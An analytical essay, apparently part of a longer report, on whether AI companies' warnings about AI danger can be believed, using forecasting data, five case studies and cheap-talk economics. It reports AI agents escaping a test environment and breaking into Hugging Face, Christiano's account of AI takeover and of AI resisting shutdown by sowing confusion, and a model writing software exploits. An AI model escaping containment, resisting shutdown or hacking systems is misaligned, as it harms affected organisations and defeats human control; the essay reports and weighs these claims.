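This is the closest precedent for a warning about AI from someone with a commercial stake. One large difference is that the drug companies sold the remedy, so fear of flu directly raised their sales, whereas an AI company that warns of catastrophe is warning about its own product.

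### When prevention works

Many old computer programs stored years as two digits, so they would have read 2000 as 1900. Engineers warned that banks, power grids and hospitals could fail at midnight on December 31, 1999, and the US government estimated that Americans would spend about $100 billion on the problem. Very little went wrong, which is what one would expect whether the repairs had worked or the warnings had been exaggerated.

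Better evidence comes from systems that nobody repaired properly. Italy did much less than the United States and had few serious problems, so Americans probably spent more than they needed to. But Italy also used corrected software from abroad, and the danger was real. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer with the fault miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results for their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

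The same puzzle could arise with AI. If governments impose strict limits and no catastrophe follows, campaigners will credit the limits and critics will say there was never any danger. Inspectors could help by publishing what they find before a system's release, because a hidden goal they discovered and removed would be evidence of danger even if nobody was harmed.

### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

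Tornadoes offer the best real-life evidence, because American forecasters issue thousands of warnings a year and most are false alarms. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied tornadoes in the United States between 1986 and 2004 in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). In areas where the share of warnings that had been false was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. Places with many false alarms may differ in ways they couldn't measure, but the simplest explanation is that some people had stopped taking shelter.

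Laboratory experiments suggest that giving probabilities can help. Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc asked people to imagine running a road maintenance company and deciding each night whether to pay for salt, with a large penalty if they didn't and the roads froze. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012), people who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than people who saw only a predicted temperature. When the forecasts became less accurate, only the people without probabilities grew reluctant to act on them.

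LeClerc and Joslyn then varied the share of false alarms directly, in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015). Participants got advice on whether to salt the roads, and it was wrong more often for some groups than for others. Slightly reducing false alarms did not clearly affect whether people followed the advice. Adding a probability to the advice made them follow it more often and make better decisions. This makes sense, because someone who hears "a 30% chance of ice" and wakes to a dry road has no reason to feel deceived.

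A forecaster of AI catastrophe should therefore give a number, and repeat it when nothing has happened. But the participants made the same kind of decision many times and could see that a 30% chance of ice often meant no ice. Nobody can learn this way what a 10% chance of extinction means. And if newspapers report "10%" as "AI will kill us all", their readers will remember a false alarm.

### What ten quiet years would show

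Suppose a researcher puts the risk of AI catastrophe in the next decade at 10%, a sceptic puts it at 0.1%, and a listener thinks each is equally likely to be right. Ten years pass without a catastrophe. This outcome had a probability of 0.9 if the researcher was right and 0.999 if the sceptic was. The chance that the researcher was right is now 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.999), or about 47%. The listener has learned almost nothing about who was right, although the sceptic will probably feel vindicated.

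If the risk stayed the same in every decade, it would take about 280 years without a catastrophe to lower the listener's confidence in the researcher from 50% to 5%. Higher estimates are easier to discredit. Ten years without a catastrophe would lower the listener's confidence to 33% if the researcher had said 50%, and to about 1% if the researcher had said 99%. Roman Yampolskiy, who does say 99%, would risk his reputation if he attached a date to the figure.

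The test is also biased against people who warn of extinction, because nobody would be left to score their forecasts if it happened. A newspaper that kept a tally would always find that they had been wrong, however good their estimates were.

### Forecasts that can fail sooner

One remedy is to publish forecasts of events that would come before the disaster and on which the two sides disagree. Suppose the researcher gives a 60% chance of some warning sign within a year, and the sceptic gives 10%. If the sign doesn't appear, a listener who began at even odds should lower the chance that the researcher is right to 31%. That is a bigger drop than ten years without the disaster would justify, and three independent failed forecasts would lower the chance to 8%. If the sign does appear, the chance rises to 86%.

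The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included many short-term questions, 38 of which had been settled by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities people had assigned to AI progress that later happened.

| What AI achieved | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
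| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters did worse on all four questions. But the rest of the results don't support trusting the experts' 3% for extinction from AI by 2100 more than the superforecasters' 0.38%. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were also too optimistic about green technology, where the experts did worse. They predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. The climate experts were different people from the AI experts, but experts in both fields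 may tend to expect fast progress in their own, which would have helped their accuracy only in AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether people who made better short-range forecasts gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero. So far, then, someone's record of forecasting AI benchmarks gives little reason to believe or dismiss their p(doom).

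*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt between 2021 and 2023, in which both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks. The experts' forecasts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters kept guessing too low.

People who worry about AI have also forecast its progress fairly well over one year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 people, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Their median forecast for the best AI score on a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They underestimated the score on a hacking test (62% forecast, 82% actual) and the annualised revenues of three leading AI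 companies ($16 billion forecast, $30.4 billion actual). People who expected human-level AI before 2030 were no more accurate than the rest.

They also overestimated how worried other people would be. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did.

Intermediate forecasts have two serious weaknesses. The first is that AI is becoming too capable for the tests to measure well. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at the AI evaluator METR, gave a median forecast that by the end of the year AI would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. In March, she admitted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this already looked much too low. The estimate for the best model was then about 12 hours, but METR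 had so few very long tasks that the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. If it was near the top of that range, AI had already passed her year-end forecast. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities METR tracks were getting harder to measure.

Cotra's admission is still a good example of how to handle a failed forecast. She had published a date and a range, so readers could see that she was wrong, and she told them ten months early.

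The other weakness is that most of these forecasts are about what AI can do, while much of the disagreement is about which goals it will pursue. Yann LeCun could accept every forecast in the table and still expect engineers to keep AI obedient. People could test that expectation by forecasting how often next year's systems will resist correction without having been trained to resist it.

### A warning with a date

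Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human ratings, warned in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Because the warning included no probability or date, nobody could ever show it to be wrong.

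Christiano was more specific two months later. On November 9, he opened the first of three lectures in Toronto by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that even the US president could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. He said the chance was "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, but he hoped the real figure was lower because governments might slow development down.

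A week later, Christiano said on the podcast *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) that the risk of a takeover was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year", and significantly higher than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. This became "about 10%" in the headline of *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), although someone who thought the risk was 5% could have used the same words. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen.

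The date makes the warning only slightly easier to test. Suppose developers go at full speed and there is no takeover by November 2029. A listener who had thought Christiano's 50% estimate and a sceptic's 1% equally likely to be right should now give Christiano's a 34% chance. His estimate would have lost real credibility but would be far from refuted. If governments do slow AI down, the estimate will not have been tested, and people may well argue about whether the slowdown was enough to count.

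Even a takeover might not settle the matter quickly. In another of the lectures, Christiano said that an AI resisting a shutdown could spread confusion, so that ordinary people couldn't tell whether the AI, a government or a technology company was to blame (reported in Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

Christiano's most testable claim is about capability. He told Patel there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If superintelligence arrives by November 2027, someone who had been split 50-50 between him and a sceptic who said 2% should become 94% confident that Christiano was right. If it doesn't, their confidence in him should drop only to about 40%, because he too thought it would probably take longer.

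Rival forecasters can make such tests more informative by looking for events on which they disagree. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that an explosion in AI capability before 2029 will produce systems more competent than any human expert, and Ege Erdil gives about 20%. Erdil also predicts that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. The laundry prediction is easy to check, but the result would do little to settle their disagreement, because Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027 and would presumably also expect AI to be able to fold laundry by then.

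## How have AI companies' warnings about their own products been received?

AI companies have warned about their own products since at least 2019. Five of these warnings drew wide attention, and there is now enough evidence to compare some of them with what followed.

### GPT-2, February 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible prose, but at first released only a much smaller version. It feared people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations in bulk. It admitted it wasn't sure this was the right decision.

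OpenAI was then a nonprofit with no products for sale, but it needed money. In March it set up a company that could take outside investment, and in July Microsoft put in $1 billion. The publicity may have helped. But withholding the model lost OpenAI goodwill among researchers, who usually publish their models so that others can check the results. Anima Anandkumar, then at the chip maker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science. Newspapers reported that OpenAI had built an AI too dangerous to release, a much stronger claim than OpenAI had made.

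OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then, two graduate students had trained and published their own copy. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse". People can't easily spot convincing machine-written text, so some misuse probably went unnoticed, but widespread misuse would have been hard to miss. In a test at Cornell University, readers rated the full model's writing 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for a version half its size that was already public. Withholding the full model for the last few months therefore did very little to protect people.

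### The extinction statement, May 2023

The one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war contains no probability, date or policy. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, along with hundreds of others. The organisers wrote that they wanted to open up discussion and show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously, according to Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Are Trying to Find*.

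The company heads could hope to look responsible and gain a say in future rules, though they also risked inviting strict ones. Critics noticed that a week earlier, Altman had said OpenAI might "cease operations" in the European Union because of its planned AI Act, which would make companies publish summaries of the copyrighted data they train on. The linguist Emily Bender told Vice that the statement looked like a "media stunt" that made the technology seem more powerful than it was and drew attention away from harms such as biased systems and surveillance.

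Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face called it misleading to put AI "on the same level as climate change and pandemics", because those are hurting people now and the danger from AI is hypothetical. The statement compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war, not climate change. A global nuclear war is also hypothetical, but few people think governments should ignore it for that reason. The computer scientist Deborah Raji made the better complaint that a problem shouldn't need to threaten extinction before anyone treats it as important.

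Nothing since 2023 has confirmed or refuted the statement, and nothing could have, because it makes no forecast.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a model that had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access, so that they could repair their software first. It supported this programme, Project Glasswing, with up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic gave up sales for a while but gained publicity and some very large partners.

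Within three days, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) called fear "the ultimate sales pitch" in *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*. Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a sceptic who complained that Anthropic was boasting of a powerful model that outsiders couldn't evaluate. Rob Wiblin responded in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* to people who thought his video about the model had been too alarmist, and put himself at "50/50".

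The AI Security Institute, a British government body, was able to evaluate Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up from earlier ones, most clearly on simulated attacks that take many steps. But Tom Quinn reported that the institute couldn't tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

The most thorough review, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), came two months after the announcement. It separates the ability to find flaws in software from the ability to write exploits, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw. An attacker needs both abilities, and Anthropic had claimed them together.

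Epoch AI combined about 15 tests of skill at exploits into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Much of the jump came from four sets of tests, and Anthropic is named as the maker of only one. On another of the four, run by the AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview completed an attack on a simulated network in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. Some sceptics said GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview, but they were often looking at scores for an early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests too easy to show a difference between the two.

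The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on the search had also risen sharply, so the higher counts don't necessarily mean that the tools had got better at finding flaws. One company claimed that even small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The hardest case was curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools.

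Epoch AI concluded that the leap in writing exploits was real, but that the improvement in finding flaws may have come more from raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws mattered. So Anthropic was right about exploits and may have overstated the improvement in finding flaws. The complaint that nobody outside the company could check its claim was fair in April but much weaker by June.

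Anthropic didn't try a general release in April, so it is unclear whether one would have caused a wave of attacks, just as it is unclear how much damage the computer repairs before the year 2000 prevented. GPT-5.5 came out without causing a catastrophe, but it was weaker at exploits than Anthropic's model.

### A resignation before a share sale, September 2026

Jacob Coxon wrote in his resignation post that AI developers sincerely think their work could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. The post drew over 110 million views on X. His colleague Evan Hubinger publicly backed him, put the chance at more than 10% within ten years, and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

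Axios reported that people widely took Hubinger's post for either a terrible communications mistake or deliberate fear marketing, weeks before a planned share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. These readings can't easily both be right, since one assumes that the post hurt the company and the other that it helped. Anthropic and OpenAI were both trying to persuade investors that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models were safe, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). An employee who says there is no plan for controlling the product makes it harder to reassure governments, and probably harder to persuade investors too. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, was convening a briefing for senators on AI's dangers.

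Neither Coxon nor Hubinger said much that was new. Fortune (2026) attributes the difference in reception to what the public already felt. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak about the dangers, people were mostly astonished by ChatGPT, and there was no backlash for his warning to add to. By 2026, many Americans were angry about jobs, electricity bills and data centres. If this is right, the warning spread partly because people already disliked the industry, which would be unusual for an advertisement.

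Another complaint, made by Forlini (2026) in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, was that the post made the public anxious without saying how to respond. This does not bear on whether Coxon was right, but research on radon and other hazards suggests that warnings without this guidance often produce only worry.

### The cryptography statement, December 2026

The fifth warning concerned the mathematics that keeps online data private, and many people confused two separate discoveries.

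Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in the summer, described new attacks on two methods of protecting data and said that neither affected any system in use. In November the company privately showed cryptographers a further result, about codes designed to withstand future quantum computers. Rumours then spread that AI had broken encryption altogether. Mallory Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to* (2026) relates that even the launch of a group of respected cryptographers to assess such findings alarmed people, who took it as a sign that something terrible had happened. When Anthropic published the result on November 30, the group found that the proposed attack would take more computation than attacks already known, so it broke nothing in practice.

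The next day, in *Anthropic's AI encryption scare was a PR stunt. It didn't break anything*, Paul Walsh (2026) accused the company of causing a week of global panic for nothing. He noted that even Anthropic admitted its findings had no practical consequences for today's security. That somewhat weakens his accusation, since a company trying to frighten people wouldn't normally admit this. Much of the panic came before publication, from people guessing at what Anthropic would say.

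On December 2 the US National Security Agency (NSA) revealed that AI companies had told it about a different discovery that affected cryptography already in use. It urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to switch to the newer codes immediately. The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said in a separate statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed and that people should not underestimate it. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces his post. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin fell sharply and shares in cybersecurity companies soared.

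Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the second discovery on December 3, two days before the companies described it. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told reporters "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", and that it was "not in the same ballpark" as the result Anthropic had published (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The companies had told the NSA, the centre's American partner, which then told the centre. But this was a claim about mathematics, which government specialists can check without trusting whoever made it.

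On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses did not affect the newest US standards and were not an immediate threat to the public. The companies would not publish their methods and would move their own systems to the newer codes by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

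OpenAI and Anthropic did stand to gain something from their warning. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) points out that they also used the statement to argue against restricting American AI companies' research on cryptography. But they also had to pay for a faster switch to new codes, and the warning gave governments one more reason to regulate them. So far, only a small group knows which codes the discovery affects and whether it breaks them or only weakens them. Outsiders know from two governments that the warning has a real basis, but they can't judge how serious the threat is or check the companies' assurance that it isn't immediate.

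Anyone who read Walsh on December 1 and then dismissed the NSA's warning on December 2 as more of the same would have been wrong, because his complaint was about only an earlier finding.

### Danger as an advertisement

Critics make two arguments about why AI companies would warn about their own products. One is that calling a product dangerous advertises it as powerful. The Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (2023), published two months before the extinction statement, argued that "apocalyptic AI marketing" encourages people to try the frightening product. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* draws a parallel with social media: people who claimed that the data firm Cambridge Analytica had swung elections through Facebook supported Facebook's claim to advertisers that it could change people's minds.

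The communication scholar Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, gives the most careful version of the argument that these warnings work as marketing. AI is extremely expensive to develop and hasn't yet shown that it can earn the money back, so the companies have to convince investors that they are building the most powerful technology in history. Warning that AI might end history makes it sound that powerful. If AI can wipe out civilisation, he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails". He doesn't accuse Coxon or Amodei of lying, and says the warnings can help to sell shares, "intentional or not", even if the risks are real.

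The abilities that make AI dangerous are largely the ones that make it useful. A model that writes excellent exploits is very valuable to a company that wants to test its own defences, so the warning about Mythos Preview did describe the product's quality. The same argument would be a bad one for most products, since a risk of explosion doesn't make a chemical plant better.

A company that warns about misalignment, by contrast, is saying that its system is very capable but may not do what its owner wants. The capability may impress an employer, but nobody wants an assistant that pursues its own goals. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, the economist Noah Smith (2026) illustrates this with an imaginary salesman whose microwave cooks perfectly, paralyses the whole family and has a 2 to 25% chance of something much worse.

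Serazio's own research gives Smith some support. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. Companies apparently prefer to advertise everyday uses to customers, such as book clubs and letters. Investors may well be more excited by danger. A fair test would compare what the companies tell investors in private with what they tell customers and legislators.

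### Danger as a distraction

The other argument is that talk of distant risks displaces rules about present ones. Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, published by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, compares the AI industry with the tobacco industry. In December 1953, American cigarette makers met in New York and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives discovered a new tactic, changing the subject to a bigger harm that hadn't happened yet.

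Kayser-Bril's main evidence is about timing. Official documents on AI risk from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 discussed documented harms and never mentioned the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the language of the extinction statement and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. He also points out that none of the executives who called for a pause in March 2023 then paused. Elon Musk, the best known of them, founded an AI company that year.

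This shows that some of those executives didn't act on their words, but it's weak evidence that the warnings changed the law. ChatGPT appeared between the 2021 document and the 2023 speech, and it would have changed how officials talked about AI even without the warnings. The final AI Act, adopted in 2024, kept a duty to summarise training data, close to the one Altman had objected to. It also added special duties for the most powerful general models that weren't in the Commission's 2021 proposal. If the companies talked about catastrophe to escape regulation, they got more of it in at least one respect. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi also count against the argument, because headlines about extinction didn't consistently make readers care less about present harms, though the experiments tested the public, not legislators.

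The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, makes a version of this criticism that is harder to dismiss. He thinks Coxon and Hubinger spoke in good faith, but worries that such talk makes people less likely to ask who is responsible when something goes wrong. His example is the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. News reports said that the AI had "gone rogue", but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards for the test and that its engineers had accidentally left a route to the internet.

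Ball is right about the door. But the incident is also evidence for the people he criticises, because once the agents had the chance, they did something harmful that nobody had asked them to do. A company can be negligent and its system still be dangerous, in which case the negligence matters more.

### Two arguments, two kinds of behaviour

Critics often make both arguments together, as Bender did in 2023, but the two motives should lead companies to give different warnings. A company that wants to advertise its power would tell investors and buyers about close, specific dangers from its own product. One that wants to avoid regulation would tell legislators about remote, vague dangers and keep quiet about what its present products can do.

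The restriction of Mythos Preview fits the first pattern well but the second very badly, because it made every government aware that a 2026 product could break into major operating systems. The extinction statement fits the second pattern better, but Altman's testimony to the US Congress the same month does not fit it. He had written in 2015 that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* notes that he did not mention this threat to Congress and instead listed privacy, children's safety, disinformation and similar concerns. Under the second pattern, he would have been distracting people from those subjects.

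The cryptography statement fits neither pattern neatly. The companies used most of it to reassure people, although they also disclosed how capable their unreleased models were. A determined critic can explain this too, by saying that companies raise alarm to advertise their products and offer reassurance to protect their share price. But if every possible statement counts as hype, calling a statement hype gives a listener no information about it.

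### How good are the replies?

Defenders of the warnings often reply that the worry is older than the companies. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that the idea of a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false" because the concerns go back decades. *If Anyone Builds It* was written by two researchers who say they advised Altman and Musk against founding OpenAI. Ball himself mentions Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and Stephen Hawking's warnings in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*.

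This disproves the claim that companies invented the danger to sell products, but it doesn't show why they talk about it now. They could still be using an older idea as advertising. Krueger allowed for this when he said that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products.

It also doesn't answer the argument made by Serazio, who grants that the speakers are sincere. A market can favour warnings that sell even if nobody is lying. When a company's employees hold many sincere opinions, its press office will probably spend more time on the ones that impress investors. Listeners would then hear a skewed selection of honest statements. Hubinger's post is a poor example of this, because he criticised his employer's lack of a plan, which no press office would choose to promote.

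A second reply is that most large technology companies play the danger down, though they should be spreading fear if it sells AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, chose "more hysterical". Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that nearly all AI companies need, told an interviewer in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology.

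These remarks are several years old. One objection is that Microsoft and Meta already had customers and a lot to lose from regulation, while a young company needs attention. This explains Zuckerberg's remarks better than those of Huang, whose company benefited whenever anyone invested in AI. On balance, the remarks considerably weaken the advertising argument. They weaken the distraction argument less, because a company can resist regulation either by denying a danger or by changing the subject.

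Altman's record can be read as evidence for or against the view that AI companies use fear as marketing. In late 2023, after years of grim remarks, he said "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct". Someone who thinks that fear sells would have expected him to get gloomier as OpenAI grew. A cynic could answer that he used fear to attract donors and idealistic staff, then dropped it once he needed ordinary customers. He may also just have changed his mind.

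Some people who warn about AI have no AI to sell. They include Hinton, who left Google, and Lina Khan, who put the chance of AI killing everyone at about 15% in 2023, when she headed the US Federal Trade Commission. If Anyone Builds It also makes this reply to critics, though the book is itself for sale. Critics answer that such people may have picked up the idea from the industry. Ball argues in his second article that AI companies have set the terms of the debate, and that journalists wrongly assume the makers of a technology know best what it will do. He has a point about politicians who say only that experts are worried, because they add no evidence to what the experts said. His argument is weaker against Hinton, who could still be wrong but helped invent the methods the companies use and doesn't need the companies to explain AI to him.

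The last reply, which *If Anyone Builds It* also makes, is that a speaker's motive doesn't determine whether a claim is true. This rebuts anyone who concludes that a warning is false because the company profits from giving it. But it doesn't help a company that wants people to believe its estimate, because listeners who set motives aside can judge only the arguments. Defenders can't dismiss questions about motive and also cite the number of worried executives as evidence.

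### What outsiders could check

The five warnings differ most in whether anybody outside the company could test them.

| Warning | What the company could gain | Who could check it | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Publicity before raising money | Anyone, after nine months | Convincing text, little sign of misuse |
| Extinction statement, 2023 | A responsible image, influence on rules | Nobody | Nothing so far |
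| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Publicity, large partners | A government institute and selected companies, then reviewers within about two months | A real leap in exploits, an unclear gain in finding flaws |
| Coxon and Hubinger, 2026 | Possibly investors' interest, though also a political backlash | Nobody, for the estimate | Nothing so far |
| Cryptography, 2026 | An argument against research limits | Government agencies, but not yet the public | The discovery is real, its size is secret |

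In all three cases about a specific ability, outsiders found that the company had described something real. They also found that the concern about GPT-2 was excessive and that the claims for Mythos Preview were perhaps too strong. This record is better than the charge of hype would suggest, but it covers only three cases, all of which became famous.

This record also doesn't show that the extinction estimates are reliable, because people can report accurately what they have seen and still forecast poorly. Anthropic's staff had watched Mythos Preview break into software before they said it could, but nobody has watched an AI take control from humanity, so Hubinger had to rely on an argument about systems that don't exist yet.

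Parts of the September warning can still be checked. Coxon made a claim about what his colleagues believe, and an anonymous survey of staff at the leading companies could show whether most of them agree. Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence. If the company disagrees, it can publish its plan and let other researchers look for flaws.

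## When can someone who profits from AI be believed about its dangers?

A warning from an AI company is good evidence of danger only if the company would probably have kept quiet had there been no danger. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, then hears a warning from a speaker with nothing to gain or lose. This speaker would have an 80% chance of giving a warning if the danger were serious and a 10% chance if it weren't. In 1,000 such situations, the danger is serious in 100, which produce 80 warnings, and the other 900 produce 90 false alarms. Since 80 of the 170 warnings are true, the listener's estimate should rise to 47% by Bayes' rule.

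The table repeats the calculation for speakers with something at stake. All the probabilities of warning are invented.

| Speaker | Warns if the danger is serious | Warns if it isn't | Listener's estimate after a warning | Listener's estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 0.8 | 0.1 | 47% | 2.4% |
| Gains by warning | 0.9 | 0.7 | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| Loses by warning | 0.4 | 0.02 | 69% | 6.4% |

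The strength of a warning as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not. The ratio is 8 for the speaker with no stake, about 1.3 for the one who gains by warning and 20 for the one who loses by it. The speaker who loses hardly ever warns without strong grounds but also keeps quiet about most real dangers, so their silence is only weakly reassuring.

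### Which kind of speaker is an AI company?

Critics who accuse AI companies of hype put them in the second row, with speakers who gain by warning, and defenders put them in the third, with speakers who lose by it. A listener who can't decide might give each view an even chance. The listener should then expect the company to warn with a probability of 0.65 if the danger is serious and 0.36 if it isn't, so a warning should raise the listener's estimate only to 17%. This is much closer to the critics' 12.5% than to the defenders' 69%, because a speaker who gains by warning gives so many false alarms. The listener would have to be about 95% sure that the company loses by warning for its warning to count as much as one from a speaker with no stake.

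It is hard to be that sure, because the same warning can help the company with one audience and hurt it with another.

| Audience | How a warning could help the company | How it could hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | It makes the technology sound powerful | It suggests lawsuits, strict rules and lost sales |
| Recruits | It attracts researchers who care about safety | It may persuade some that the work is wrong |
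| Customers | It suggests great ability | It suggests a product that may not obey them |
| Regulators | The company looks responsible and may help write the rules | They may restrict or ban what it sells |

A reputation for safety can help an AI company recruit. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, then resigned that September with a warning about extinction, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026).

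In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, the economists Farrell and Gibbons (1989) consider a speaker who knows the truth and addresses two audiences with claims that are free to make, can't be checked and don't bind anyone. They mention a firm that always wants a high credit rating and low wage demands. In private, it can't be believed when it tells lenders it is profitable or tells its union it is poor. But if it has to say the same thing to both in public, its reason to overstate its profits works against its reason to understate them, and it may tell the truth.

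An AI company could be in a similar position. Suppose it gains $5 billion by convincing investors that its AI is dangerous if the AI is dangerous, but only $2 billion if it isn't, because investors will eventually notice that the harmless system is also weak. Convincing regulators of the danger costs the company $3 billion either way. If it spoke to each audience privately, it would always tell investors that its AI is dangerous and always tell regulators that it isn't, so neither could learn anything. If it spoke to both publicly, a true warning would earn it a net $2 billion and a false one would lose it $1 billion, so both could believe what it says.

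This result depends on the sums involved. If a false warning were also worth $5 billion with investors, the company would warn everybody whether or not the danger was real. If regulators could do $6 billion of damage, it would always reassure everybody. Listeners who don't know these sums can't tell which case they are in.

A second audience can also make a speaker less honest. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of letters of recommendation, which may be less frank if the candidate will read them. Similarly, an AI executive might tell a regulator in private how badly a safety test went, but not with investors listening. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, by Battaglini and Makarov, tested this kind of situation in a laboratory game and found clear evidence that adding a second audience changes what the speaker communicates to the first.

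### How much can cheap talk convey?

Cheap talk can still convey some information if the speaker's and listener's interests partly align. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a speaker whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's can credibly report only a range in which the truth lies, and can convey more information when their interests are closer.

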